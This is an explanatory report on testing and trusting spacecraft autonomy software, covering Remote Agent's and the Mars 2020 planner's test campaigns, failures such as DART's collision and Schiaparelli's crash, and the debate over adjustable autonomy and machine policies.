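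An astronaut solving such problems without waiting for Earth needs to understand why a robot has stopped. Filthaut and colleagues compared two views for this, using a simulated version of Justin and 16 DLR employees. Half saw the scene through the robot's camera, and half saw the robot from outside, as in many video games. Everyone used the robot to fetch and install a power cell, and on the way it met obstacles or could not reach its target. The average workload score was 24.5 with the outside view and 41 with the robot's camera. In a separate online test with 42 people, the outside view also made errors easier to identify and correct. The groups were small and many of the employees already knew the robot, but the result fits the finding from Trestle that a person can help quickly only after seeing enough of what went wrong.

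## How is software tested when its decisions cannot be listed in advance?

Engineers test the software in a small, carefully chosen share of the situations it could face, and they limit what it may do until it has a record of use. A fixed command sequence is easier to test, because they can rehearse it on the ground in the same order and with the same timing as in flight. An onboard planner makes its schedule from conditions that nobody knows beforehand, and it could produce far more schedules than anyone can test.

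Suppose a plan has ten activities, and each can finish early, finish on time, finish late or fail. The number of combinations is:

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

Twenty activities give over a trillion combinations. A simulator running at eight times normal speed needs about three hours for one sol, so simulating a million combinations would take about 370 years. Many combinations would lead to the same schedule, but the count leaves out temperature and battery charge, which can take any value within a range.

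### Remote Agent's testbeds

Remote Agent, which controlled the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999 based on goals it was given, posed this problem on a small scale because it had to operate for only a few days. Its developers took the scenario they expected to fly as a baseline and tested variations that changed the goals, the timing and severity of faults, and the responses of the other flight software.

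The best testbeds connected a flight computer to spare spacecraft hardware. Several teams competed for them, they were hard to set up, and they ran no faster than the spacecraft itself. Bernard and colleagues report that the team could run only 10 tests in four weeks on one such testbed. The team therefore arranged its testing as a pyramid, with hundreds of tests on cheap machines and a few on the best ones.

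| Testbed | What it consisted of | Processor speed compared with the spacecraft | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | Simple simulators | 35 times | 269 of the planner, for each of six releases |
| Babybed | Simple simulators | 7 times | More than 300, for each of six releases |
| Papabed | Flight-type processor, the mission's own simulators | Same | 10, once |
| Hotbench | Flight-type processor, spare flight hardware | Same | 10, for each of two releases |
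| Deep Space 1 testbed | Flight-type processor, spare flight hardware | Same | 2, on the final release |

The simple simulators could also skip idle time, so the six-day scenario ran in less than an hour. Remote Agent exchanged messages with the rest of the flight software in the same way on every testbed, so the team expected most results from the cheap machines to hold on the expensive ones.

A simulator contains only what its developers know about the spacecraft, and the executive's models needed corrections each time the software moved to a more realistic testbed. The team filed 580 problem reports in two years, 91 of them in the last four months, after it had begun serious work with the real flight software.

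Remote Agent's safety tests were more manageable because a single command could disable it. With that safeguard, the software could endanger the spacecraft only by using too much memory, processor time or radio capacity, or by issuing a harmful command. The team ran a script that used up those resources. To guard against harmful commands, spacecraft engineers reviewed the commands from normal runs, and a program checked them against the flight rules.

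### What the planner's tests missed

For the planner, the team listed the quantities that define a scenario and generated tests in which every pair of values occurred at least once. Four quantities with three possible values each, for example, have 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests cover every pair.

Those nine tests cover only a third of the possible combinations of any three quantities. A fault that occurs only with one particular combination of three values would therefore go undetected two times out of three.

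One problem in Remote Agent's planner depended on three values: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next chance to take navigation pictures, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. Nayak and colleagues say that tests covering pairs of values could not reliably detect it. The testers had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour.

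The late change from a six-day scenario to a two-day one made planning harder. The longer scenario had spare time between activities, which let the planner find a solution without undoing earlier choices. In the shorter one, the planner had to backtrack, and in early 1999 the team found cases where it could not finish a plan within its time limit.

The team had no time to repeat the whole test programme, so they concentrated on when the planner might have to make a new plan. Any of the 172,800 seconds in two days was a possible starting time. From their knowledge of the planner's model, engineers identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. That is about 2,000 times fewer than the total, or a little over three orders of magnitude, rather than the more than four that Bernard and colleagues claim.

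The 88 tests revealed two new errors. Their results also implied that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of starting times, or about 14 minutes in the two days, and the team wrote a procedure for that case. Choosing tests by the structure of the problem was probably the best idea in the campaign, but it depends on people finding all the boundaries.

From January 1999, a board of senior team members voted on every proposed change to the code, because each fix altered software that had already passed its tests. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. It often preferred to leave a known error in the flight software and adjust the scenario to avoid it.

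### Checking every order of events

Tests are especially weak at finding errors that depend on the order in which a program's threads run their steps. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. A test runs one of them, and the tester usually can't choose which.

A model checker explores all of these possibilities in a simplified model of a program, without following each order separately. Each thread can be at one of 11 points, before its first step or after any of the ten, so two threads have only 121 combinations of positions. The checker visits each reachable combination and tests whether it breaks a stated rule. If one does, the checker prints the steps that led there.

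The number of combinations still grows quickly. Five such threads have 161,051 combinations, before counting the values of any variables, so engineers have to leave out much of the real program.

*Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001) describes how researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center applied a model checker called SPIN to part of Remote Agent's executive in April and May 1997. This part kept tasks from interfering with each other. A task that needed the camera on, for example, would "lock" that condition so that no other task could switch the camera off. A separate program waited until something changed, then checked that every locked condition still held.

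The researchers wrote two rules for the model:

- A task must release all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it must stop.

Havelund and colleagues report reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. Writing the model took 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one week. Each run of the SPIN model checker took at most 20 seconds and examined between 3,000 and 200,000 states.

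It led them to five errors. One broke the first rule. If the watcher interrupted a task just as it was releasing a lock, the task ended but the lock stayed in place. Three others broke the second rule, and the fifth only wasted time by running some code twice. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found these errors.

One of the three errors was the same kind of error that later stopped Remote Agent in flight: the watcher could miss an event that arrived just as it was going to sleep. The researchers proposed a fix for it in 1997. The code that failed in space was in another part of the executive, and programmers wrote it after the SPIN study ended. The study was meant to try out the method, and nobody had the staff to repeat it on the whole program.

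After the failure, the same group at Ames challenged itself to find the error with a model checker. Starting on a Friday afternoon, some members read the executive's code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others, who had not been told where the suspected error was, built a model from those lines. By Sunday morning, the model checker had found the deadlock.

In 1997 the group found an error similar to the flight error, but in different code. Its answer to whether verification could have caught the flight error, given in Pecheur's *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, is therefore too generous: "V&V found it... two years ago!" In the weekend exercise, the group already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some members recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise still shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion about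 a small piece of code.

The researchers simplified the code by judgement and did not prove that the model would keep every error in it. The model could therefore have passed while the real program was still wrong, so a clean result would have been less informative than the errors they found.

Repeated testing has a different limit, which is that the runs must resemble real use. If they do, 3,000 runs without a failure give about 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in 1,000 runs. The deadlock had not occurred in thousands of runs on the ground testbeds. But the order in which threads take turns depends on what else the computer is doing, and the spacecraft's computer was doing slightly different work from the testbeds.

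### Testing the Mars 2020 planner

Perseverance's Onboard Planner gets a new plan almost every working day, so JPL could not test it around a single scenario. The test campaign began in October 2021. Reich and Chien (2025) explain in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that tests of earlier planners on the Earth Observing-1 and IPEX satellites relied mainly on whole scenarios, but that a rover's activities and surroundings vary too much for that.

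The engineers therefore mostly tested one capability at a time. They wrote separate tests for heating, waking and sleeping, dependencies between activities, the handover from one plan to the next, and the planner's interaction with fault protection. Heating has many special cases, so they changed the simulated temperatures and the planner's heating tables to trigger each one. Such tests can show that a function works in a situation someone anticipated, even if the rover has never encountered it. They provide less evidence about what happens when several functions interact.

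The team replayed past days of the mission to cover some of those interactions. The rover had by then worked for about 500 sols under fixed master sequences, and engineers converted those plans into the planner's format. The plans included drives, remote observations, arm work and sampling. The rover had also recorded how long activities actually took, how warm its parts were and how much charge the battery held.

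JPL used four test venues, which again trade realism for speed.

| Venue | What is real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's flight code | Developing tests quickly |
| Work Station Test Set | All the flight software | Most of the formal tests, at up to eight times normal speed |
| Mission System Testbed | The flight software and a flight-type computer | Tests that depend on the computer |
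| Vehicle System Testbed | Also the battery, heating, motors and instruments | Whole-system tests with real driving and pictures |

A test could last several simulated sols, so engineers automated the work from setting up the venue to analysing the results. They could then start a group of tests and leave it running.

### A proof that scheduling ends

Remote Agent's planner could search until it ran out of time. The Mars 2020 team proved that its scheduler always finishes, by showing that each part of the calculation has a limit set by the size of its input.

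An early version of the scheduler calculated when to start heating a motor using a root-finding method, which tries successive values until one fits and was not guaranteed to finish. The team replaced it with a table lookup, which takes the same time whatever the answer.

The proof covers every possible plan, which no set of tests can do. But it establishes only that the scheduler stops, and the resulting schedule could still be poor. The proof also applies to the method rather than the code, so a programming mistake could still keep the scheduler from stopping. Reich and Chien class the proof among their informal methods, so it was probably worked out on paper rather than checked by a computer.

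### Why JPL dropped the random tests

JPL had planned formal Monte Carlo tests, in which a computer runs a plan many times while randomly varying conditions such as temperature and the length of activities. Reich and Chien say that real plans and data made these tests unnecessary, but that the tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing.

This reasoning is sound for the ranges. Before landing, engineers would have had to guess how much a drive's length might vary, and a random test is only as good as such guesses. By 2022, they could look it up, so real data was a better source for random tests than guesswork. But it doesn't fully replace those tests, because each past sol provides only one combination of outcomes. Random tests could also have shown what would have happened if that day's drive had ended early while the battery was low and a motor was cold.

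The campaign included 182 test cases and produced 59 reports of problems with the planner. By early 2025, the planner had been involved in six anomalies in flight. Testing therefore seems to have caught most of the faults that mattered, though some may not have appeared yet.

### Half an hour on Mars

Most of the formal tests used only software, so JPL still had to show that the results applied to a real rover. In July and November 2022, the team ran plans on the full ground copy of the rover. These runs included the copy's first autonomous drive with the planner in control (Waldram, 2025, *Operations Rollout*).

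Three trials on Mars followed between May and July 2023:

1. The planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes. It started activities early and late, and stopped some that ran too long. The activities were dummies that moved nothing.
2. It handled radio passes, sleep, waking and heating, again with dummy activities.
3. It ran the rover for an entire sol, with real scientific and engineering work.

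Each trial tested functions whose failure would have been more serious than in the previous trial. All three succeeded, which shows that the software worked on the real rover under plans engineers had prepared well in advance, but three trials are too few to reliably reveal a fault that appears once in a hundred sols.

JPL also had to test its staff. In July 2023, over 150 of them attended a seven-session course with more than ten hours of material. From 2 to 14 August, the team rehearsed with normal staffing and deadlines, using the ground copy in place of the rover. They planned each simulated sol from the results of the previous one, so a mistake on one day could affect the next. Mars missions have rarely, if ever, held such a rehearsal while operating a rover, and staff had to do it on days when they were not planning for the real rover.

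The team met every goal of the rehearsal except testing heating that continues from one plan into the next, which it tested only partly. For about six months after the planner took over, each planning shift also included an expert in the planner's behaviour, who checked the planner's files and explained what it had done.

### A release in stages

On 25 August 2023, the ground team began planning with time windows and dependencies, while the rover still followed a fixed master sequence. The onboard planner took control on 5 October. In its first release, it could change when activities started but not their order.

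The first release of the software allowed activities to run in only one order, which made its behaviour easier to check. Without that limit, five activities could run in 120 different orders. While the rover used this release, engineers tested the features of the second, and all the ones the mission wanted were available by May 2024.

Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mission Systems Engineering*, include the team's conditions for returning to the master sequence. Several concerned the staff rather than the rover. For example, a ten-hour planning shift was acceptable on the first day, but the team would reconsider if shifts for single-sol plans kept taking 8 to 8.5 hours. Even a hint of a heating problem would probably have made the team return to the master sequence. It is sensible to write such conditions beforehand, because people who have worked on a system for years may be slow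 to admit that it isn't working.

Remote Agent had no such gradual start. Without the 12-hour test, its first run in space was also its main one. The consequences were limited because Remote Agent was an experiment that controllers could switch off. Perseverance's planner was to run the rover indefinitely, which justified months of trials.

The Mars 2020 campaign did not go further than Remote Agent's in every respect. After the deadlock, Remote Agent's developers recommended formal checks of the reasoning programs. Reich and Chien's list of formal methods for the Mars planner includes automatic tools that look for coding and memory errors, but no model checker. The planner's design is simpler than Remote Agent's, which reduces the need for one, but the planner shares a computer with many other tasks, so timing errors are still possible.

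### Do old plans test new conditions?

Replaying past sols is a weak test of how the planner will handle conditions the rover has not met. A Martian year lasts about 669 sols, so 500 sols do not cover every season. The plans from those sols also followed fixed schedules with generous margins, which the planner is meant to use up. Remote Agent's experience supports the objection, since its planner passed its tests on a six-day scenario but struggled when the team compressed the work into two days.

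Bernard and colleagues respond to such worries by arguing that confidence in complex behaviour can grow from confidence in its parts. In flight, Remote Agent's planner received a new combination of picture requests, but the team had tested how it handled each request separately. Their argument is reasonable when the parts hardly affect each other, but it fails for faults like the one that depended on three quantities at once.

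In the closest published reply from the Mars 2020 team, Hazelrig and colleagues argue for simulating only the most likely version of each sol. They argue that the rover's work leaves fewer possibilities than arithmetic alone would give. For example, most cameras work only in daylight, and the mast instruments can't be used while the arm is placing an instrument on a rock. If the planner still does something unexpected, the other flight software and fault protection can intervene.

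Part of the objection still holds, because this reply relies on limits and protection in cases that testing can't cover. That is reasonable for a rover, which can usually stop and wait, but it would be a much weaker position for a spacecraft in the last minutes before a landing.

The planner has since operated through a Martian winter, and Hazelrig and colleagues say that its flexible scheduling prevented several minor faults. By 29 January 2025, it had controlled the rover for 429 sols, and no anomaly had forced a return to the old method. If each sol carried the same risk, engineers could be 95% confident that the chance of an anomaly forcing such a return was below about 0.7% per sol, a rate that would still mean nearly five in a Martian year. The risk may also change as the rover ages, because its generator's output is falling. Engineers could prepare for this by running the old plans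 with less simulated power.

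## What has gone wrong, on board and on the ground?

Onboard software has crashed a lander and a helicopter on Mars and steered one satellite into another in Earth orbit. People on the ground have ended missions too, by sending commands that left a probe's solar panels in the dark or turned a lander's antenna away from Earth. NASA lost its Lunar Trailblazer probe in 2025 after both software errors and human mistakes within about a day.

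Grouping failures by whether onboard software or people on the ground made the decision helps to find causes, but a few selected cases cannot show which side fails more often. That would require a count of the decisions that went well, which inquiry reports don't contain. The grouping is also rough, because people wrote the software and chose its settings.

### A rendezvous that nobody could stop

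In April 2005, NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology), a different spacecraft from the DART that hit an asteroid in 2022. Its task was to approach MUBLCOM, a satellite launched in 1999, and maneuver around it without help from the ground. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* reports that DART collided with the satellite less than 11 hours into a 24-hour mission.

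DART's trouble began with a GPS receiver that measured speed wrong by about 0.6 metres a second. The spacecraft's software kept a running estimate of its position and speed and compared it with measurements. When the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from the receiver's readings, including the wrong speed. This happened about once every three minutes throughout the mission. In three minutes, an uncorrected error of 0.6 metres a second puts the position off by 108 metres.

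Accurate position readings could have corrected the estimate. But shortly before launch, engineers had lowered the gain, a setting that controls how much weight the software gives to measurements, without proper tests. The inquiry found that the original setting would have broken the cycle. The receiver's error was also a known bug, but nobody had fixed it, partly because most of the team believed that the software did not use the speed reading, and the simulator modeled the receiver's speed measurements as perfect.

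DART wasted fuel on needless corrections and also missed a waypoint. Its close-range sensor would start measuring distance only after DART flew through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. From then on the sensor supplied only an accurate direction, so DART steered straight at the satellite without knowing how far away it was.

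DART's collision-avoidance software started 83 seconds before the impact, but used the same faulty estimate. On contact, DART was approaching at 1.5 metres a second, although its calculations put it 130 metres away and backing off.

Controllers noticed a navigation problem during DART's rendezvous phase and saw its high fuel use when it began its close approach. They could not intervene because DART could not receive commands. Its designers considered this consistent with a demonstration of autonomy. By contrast, controllers could still shut down Remote Agent when it stalled in 1999.

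A command receiver would probably have helped, but a faster link would not, since signals in Earth orbit take a fraction of a second. Even with a receiver, controllers would have had to call off the approach on the basis of fuel use, because they did not realise at the time that DART had hit anything. Both spacecraft survived, but DART met none of its 14 close-range objectives.

### A lander with a negative altitude

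ESA's test lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) traces the crash to a wrong estimate of which way up the lander was. The times below are in UTC.

1. At 14:45:23 the lander released its parachute. It swung so hard that the sensor measuring its rotation reached the top of its range and raised a warning flag.
2. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate. In fact it was swinging back and forth. The calculated orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, which is nearly upside down.
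3. At 14:46:19 the radar came on and measured the distance to the ground correctly. The software used the false orientation to turn this distance into an altitude.
4. The result disagreed with the lander's other estimates for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it.
5. At 14:46:49 the lander dropped its parachute. It fired its thrusters for three seconds and switched them off at an altitude of about 3.7 kilometres.
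6. At 14:47:28 it hit the ground at about 150 metres a second.

The calculation in the third step is simple:

altitude = measured distance × cosine of the angle from vertical

If the radar measures 4 kilometres and the lander hangs straight down, the altitude is 4 kilometres. If the calculation instead treats the lander as tilted 165 degrees from vertical, the same measurement gives an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* says the thrusters should have fired for about 30 seconds. They stopped early because the rule for switching them off combined altitude and speed, and a large negative altitude satisfied it at once.

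The warning flag stayed up longer than the 15 milliseconds engineers believed it did, and nobody had measured its duration when the sensor was delivered. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds. The parachute simulations had also predicted much gentler swings than occurred.

The software detected that its data disagreed, but its designers had planned only for a faulty radar. They had not considered that the estimated orientation might be wrong, even though radar echoes from the ground were good evidence that the lander was not upside down. The inquiry recommended basic checks, for example that the altitude is not negative and has not fallen from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in a second. It believed that the lander might have landed even after the first error by using other data it had on board.

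The lander transmitted during its descent, but it hit the ground only 125 seconds after its parachute opened, which is less time than a signal from Mars takes to reach Earth even when the planets are closest. A NASA orbiter photographed the impact mark the next day. Even without any delay, controllers would have had only the 30 seconds between the radar coming on and the loss of the parachute to see the error, understand it and correct it, so an onboard check would have been a much better remedy than a faster link.

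### Ingenuity's last flight

Perseverance's companion helicopter, Ingenuity, estimated its speed by tracking surface features, much as the rover does, but with a single downward-facing camera. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), engineers designed this system for flat, pebbly ground and up to five flights. By its 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, the helicopter was among steep sand ripples with few features to track.

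On a short vertical flight, Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began its descent 19 seconds after takeoff. About a second later, its navigation software could no longer find enough surface features. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting. It most likely came down with too much sideways speed and hit the slope of a ripple, and the sudden tilt snapped all four rotor blades. Håvard Grip, its first pilot, said other scenarios also fit the data. At a briefing covered by SpaceNews, he named bland terrain as the root cause, possibly combined with steep slopes.

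Controllers regained contact the next day, but pictures showing the damage did not arrive until six days after the flight. Nobody on Earth could have intervened in the roughly 12 seconds between the loss of tracking and the landing. Even without the signal delay, a pilot would have had little time to react and would have seen much the same featureless pictures.

People decided where the helicopter flew. JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) shows that on 22 December the helicopter had crossed the widest stretch of sandy, relatively featureless ground of any of its flights, so the terrain was probably no surprise to the team. As with the sharp rocks that damaged Curiosity's wheels, the navigation software was not designed to handle this kind of ground. Flying there seems a reasonable risk for an experimental helicopter that had already flown more than 30 times farther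 than planned.

### Commands that cut off their own correction

On 29 August 1988, controllers sent new software to the Soviet probe Phobos 1, which was on its way to Mars. The Space Review reports that a one-character error switched off the system controlling the probe's orientation, which engineers would normally do only in ground tests. The flight software had no adequate safeguard against such a command. The probe could no longer keep its solar panels facing the Sun, and its batteries ran down.

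Controllers discovered the problem on 2 September, when the probe missed a scheduled contact, according to a mission history from UFRGS, a Brazilian university. By October, the Soviet Union had given up trying to revive the probe. That month, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Roald Sagdeyev, the head of the institute responsible for the mission, said someone had accidentally left out a character.

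About four days passed before anyone noticed the fault, so the signal delay of a few minutes or less made no practical difference. An earlier contact might have revealed it while the batteries still held some charge. Software that refused the command would have been a safer remedy.

NASA lost Viking Lander 1 in 1982 by trying to prolong its life. After six years on Mars, its batteries were failing, and on 19 November controllers sent it a new charging routine. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, explains that the routine overwrote the stored directions for pointing the lander's antenna at Earth. The lander then used battery settings as pointing directions. One of its two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through the same antenna, so the mistake affected both sending and receiving.

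Controllers noticed the problem when the next transmission did not arrive, and the project declared an emergency on 20 November. They first suspected the batteries, but soon found the memory error. They used an old simulation program to calculate where the antenna would be pointing, then sent commands with a very powerful transmitter, hoping the antenna would pick them up from the side.

Years of cutbacks slowed the recovery attempt. The mission had lost the computers that had sent its commands automatically, and staff at the ground stations needed about two minutes to load and check each one by hand. The rescue plan called for at least 30 commands every 20 minutes, but loading 30 by hand would have taken an hour. Engineers wrote new software to do this and first used it on 1 February 1983, more than ten weeks after the loss, but the lander never responded.

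In January 1982, controllers had sent Viking Lander 1 a fallback program that would start transmissions automatically after about two months without a command from Earth. The program guarded against a broken receiver, but it relied on the antenna directions that the new routine had overwritten. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) says engineers would still listen for an automatic transmission on 5 May, although they had concluded that they probably could not restore contact.

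A shorter signal delay would not have prevented this loss either, because the lander would have turned its antenna away at any distance. Controllers could have prevented it by comparing the new routine with a list of what was already in memory.

An error on the ground can also go unnoticed for months. Scientific American's *Human Error Caused Mars Global Surveyor Failure* reports that NASA traced the orbiter's loss in November 2006 to a mistake in an update from June. Staff had followed their procedures, but these were not good enough to catch the mistake.

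### Voyager 2's second chance

On 21 July 2023, controllers accidentally turned Voyager 2's antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. At a distance of 19.9 billion kilometres, that was enough to stop the probe from receiving ordinary commands or returning data. JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) explains that Voyager 2 resets its orientation several times a year to keep the antenna pointed at Earth. The next reset was due on 15 October, so the team expected to regain contact then even if controllers did nothing.

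The team did not have to wait that long. By 1 August, several ground antennas together had picked up the probe's carrier signal, the bare radio wave on which it sends data. The signal was too faint for the team to read data from it, but it showed that the probe was still working. A station in Australia then sent a much stronger command than usual, which JPL called a "shout", telling the probe to turn its antenna back toward Earth. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the reply took as long to return. Data began to arrive on 4 August.

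The interruption lasted two weeks. The round trip of the successful command took 37 hours, about a tenth of that time, so a shorter signal delay would have helped a little. The scheduled reset mattered more because it limited the probable loss to 86 days and let the team try the shout without depending on its success.

### Lunar Trailblazer

Lunar Trailblazer was a small NASA probe designed to map water on the Moon. NASA launched it on 26 February 2025 and lost contact a day later. NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026) reports that the probe cost $72 million and that NASA released its inquiry report after a freedom-of-information request.

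Melito (2025), in *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report*, concludes that controllers could have recovered from any one of the faults, given enough time, but not from the combination. Several of them were on board:

- Safe mode used a value with the wrong sign, which turned the solar panels away from the Sun.
- The threshold of a monitor in the power system was too low, so it repeatedly reported an excess voltage that did not exist.
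- The response to this false alarm did not stop the safe-mode commands already running. The two sets of commands collided and the computer restarted.
- After some resets, the radio came back with the wrong settings.

Controllers found the pointing error and turned the panels towards the Sun. But they did not save the correction in the memory that survives a reset, so each later reset turned the panels away again. They then prepared commands to turn the panels back and files to correct safe mode and the voltage threshold. For four hours they could see the probe's carrier signal, but the radio's settings blocked commands and data. When the radio came back with the right settings, the battery ran out within five minutes.

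The probe was only about a second away by radio, so a working link during those four hours might have saved it. The staff were also badly prepared to use the time they had. The mission had no formal team for handling anomalies, nobody was clearly in charge when one occurred, and some people worked for more than 24 hours at a stretch. The signal disappeared at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, but the on-call specialists did not join online until between about 6 and 8 a.m.

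People had missed chances to catch two of the errors before launch. Lockheed Martin, which built the probe, tested how the panels moved but never ran a complete pointing test with the final flight software. Someone noted that the two panels turned in opposite directions, and the team closed the issue, commenting that the software allowed for this. A power specialist had worked out the right voltage threshold, but the correction never reached the software.

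The loss therefore had several causes. The software reacted to a fault that did not exist, using settings that people had got wrong, and the first repair from the ground lasted only until the next reset.

### When the fallback has the same fault

In most of these failures, the outcome depended mainly on whether the spacecraft had a way to recover that did not rely on whatever had already gone wrong. Signal delay was not the main cause of any of them.

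| Mission | Check or fallback | Did the original error affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| DART (2005) | Collision avoidance | Yes, it used the same estimate of position and speed |
| Schiaparelli | Comparison of the radar with other estimates | Yes, the altitude depended on the false orientation |
| Viking Lander 1 | Automatic transmission after a long silence | Yes, it needed the overwritten antenna directions |
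| Lunar Trailblazer | Safe mode | Yes, it contained the wrong panel direction |
| Voyager 2 | Scheduled reset of its orientation | JPL expected it to work |

Voyager 2 is the only one of the five that recovered, though a high-power command from Earth restored contact before the scheduled reset could be tested. The reset still shows that a fallback can be very simple. It only had to point the antenna at Earth on a fixed date, without detecting an error or working out its cause.

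Restarting from a known state is a common way to recover, but it works only if that state is correct. DART reloaded the wrong speed each time it reset its estimate, and each of Lunar Trailblazer's resets could restore the wrong panel direction. Engineers therefore need to test the state a spacecraft returns to at least as carefully as the software that triggers the reset.

DART and Schiaparelli each acted on a bad estimate that their software did not properly check. Ingenuity's main problem was instead a lack of usable data, but it too had no adequate substitute when its camera tracking failed. The inquiry into the DART collision recommended that similar spacecraft in future carry a collision sensor completely independent of their main navigation. It also criticised the engineers for analysing only what would happen if a navigation part failed completely, and not what would happen if it kept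 working but gave slightly wrong readings.

Extra protection can also cause problems. Lunar Trailblazer's voltage monitor was meant to protect the power system, but its false alarms triggered many of the resets that led to the loss of the probe. An independent check adds safety only if engineers set its limits correctly and test what happens when it raises a false alarm.

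## How much independence should a spacecraft have, and is it a tool or a partner?

Almost everyone who builds or studies these missions accepts that a distant spacecraft must make some decisions by itself. They disagree about whether its software should also choose what the mission investigates. People on Earth still make that choice, even when software picks the individual rock. The dispute is partly about whether a rover is a tool or a partner. People who see it as a tool think only its users have scientific aims, while those who see it as a partner expect it to share their work.

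### Tool, agent or partner

William Clancey, a computer scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center, observed the scientists who worked with the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. In *Working on Mars* (2012), he argues that the scientists explored Mars through the rovers, and that the popular name "robot geologist" misdescribes the machines. A geologist wonders how a rock got there and decides what evidence would settle the question. People did both on these missions, and the rovers carried instruments to the places they chose.

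The sociologist Janet Vertesi did fieldwork with the same mission. *Seeing Like a Rover* (2015) describes how the team negotiated the rover's plans, such as its approach to a rock, and settled them by consensus. The chair of a planning meeting would ask each group in turn whether it was happy with the result. Team members also learned to think in terms of what the rover could see and reach, and used their own arms and bodies to work out its movements.

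Her account suggests that when software takes over a choice, the team negotiates earlier, when it writes the description of a good rock or ranks the day's activities. Scientists who want an unusual target have to argue for it before anyone has seen it.

Spirit and Opportunity did little by themselves, so both books describe an easy case for the tool view. Perseverance is a harder case, since its AEGIS software picked half of the laser targets on one long drive. Clancey's argument still holds, because AEGIS looks for targets that scientists have described and does not use the results itself. The argument would be much harder to defend for a spacecraft that formed its own hypotheses.

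Remote Agent's developers called their software an agent of its operators, meaning it acted on their behalf, as a travel agent does for a client. This fits Clancey's view, because an agent in this sense needs no aims of its own.

Jeffrey Bradshaw, of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, and his colleagues want machines to be closer to partners. In a 2004 article on making automation a "team player", he, Gary Klein and others set demanding conditions for this. People and machines must be able to predict and direct each other, and they must keep a shared understanding of the situation up to date.

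A Mars rover meets these conditions only partly. It reports what it did and accepts new directions, but the team learns of a problem hours later, when it is too late to discuss it. "Partner" fits better for robots that an astronaut commands from orbit with a delay of about a second. For distant spacecraft, "agent" is probably the most useful of the three words because it makes clear that the software acts for somebody who remains responsible.

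### Rules for what a machine may do

An agent needs to know what it is allowed to do. In the late 1990s, Gregory Dorais, Peter Bonasso, David Kortenkamp and colleagues at two NASA centres worked on this problem for crewed missions to Mars, whose rovers and life-support systems would run largely by themselves. They called their approach adjustable autonomy. They wanted the crew to be able to intervene at any level, from changing an overall goal to operating a single valve, but rarely to need to.

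In their account, several aspects of a spacecraft's independence can be adjusted separately, including how much choice a command leaves, how many systems the software controls, how long it works unattended, and when it may override a person. The command "find layered rock", for example, gives a rover far more choice than "drive 10 metres".

Bradshaw's group expressed such adjustments as explicit policies, which a program called KAoS could check and enforce. A policy permits an action, forbids it, requires it or lifts a requirement. A duty to ask combines two of these, because the machine may not act without approval and must request it. The following policy for a rover is invented, but its rules resemble ones that missions use:

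- The rover may measure up to two rocks with its laser after each drive, if they match the scientists' description.
- It may not enter a keep-out zone or let its battery fall below 40%.
- It must stop if its wheels slip by more than 60%, and report this at the next radio pass.
- It must ask before it drills into a rock.
- If no answer arrives, it must stay where it is and may go on taking pictures.

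The last rule matters as much as the others at Mars, because a rover that asks for help usually waits at least a sol for an answer. People therefore have to decide beforehand what it does in the meantime.

With written policies, engineers can change a permission without rewriting the program it applies to, and separate software can enforce the rule even if that program has a fault. Engineers can also check the rules for contradictions. For example, if one rule lets the rover drive until 15:00 and another requires it to stand still for a radio pass at 14:50, the team can find the conflict before sending the plan to the rover.

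A policy can govern only what the machine can detect. Perseverance's AutoNav could not follow a rule against driving on loose sand, because it does not recognise sand. People would have to turn the rule into a limit on something the rover can measure, such as slip.

### Why a single scale can mislead

Many engineers describe autonomy as a series of levels, as the European standard does with its four. Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, David Woods and Matthew Johnson criticised this approach in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They argue that the word covers at least two things: self-sufficiency, or how well a machine can manage without help, and self-directedness, or how free it is from outside control. A single number can't show both, and each combination of the two has its own problem. The examples in the table come from missions described earlier, except for Opportunity's.

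| Can it manage without help? | Is it free to act? | Likely problem | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | No | People carry the burden | Opportunity, stuck in a sand ripple in 2005 |
| Well | No | Its ability goes to waste | Perseverance in spring 2024, under a tilt limit that later proved too strict |
| Poorly | Yes | People trust it too much | The DART spacecraft of 2005, which could not receive commands |
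| Well | Yes | People cannot follow what it does | Perseverance's planner, whose choices an expert had to explain at first |

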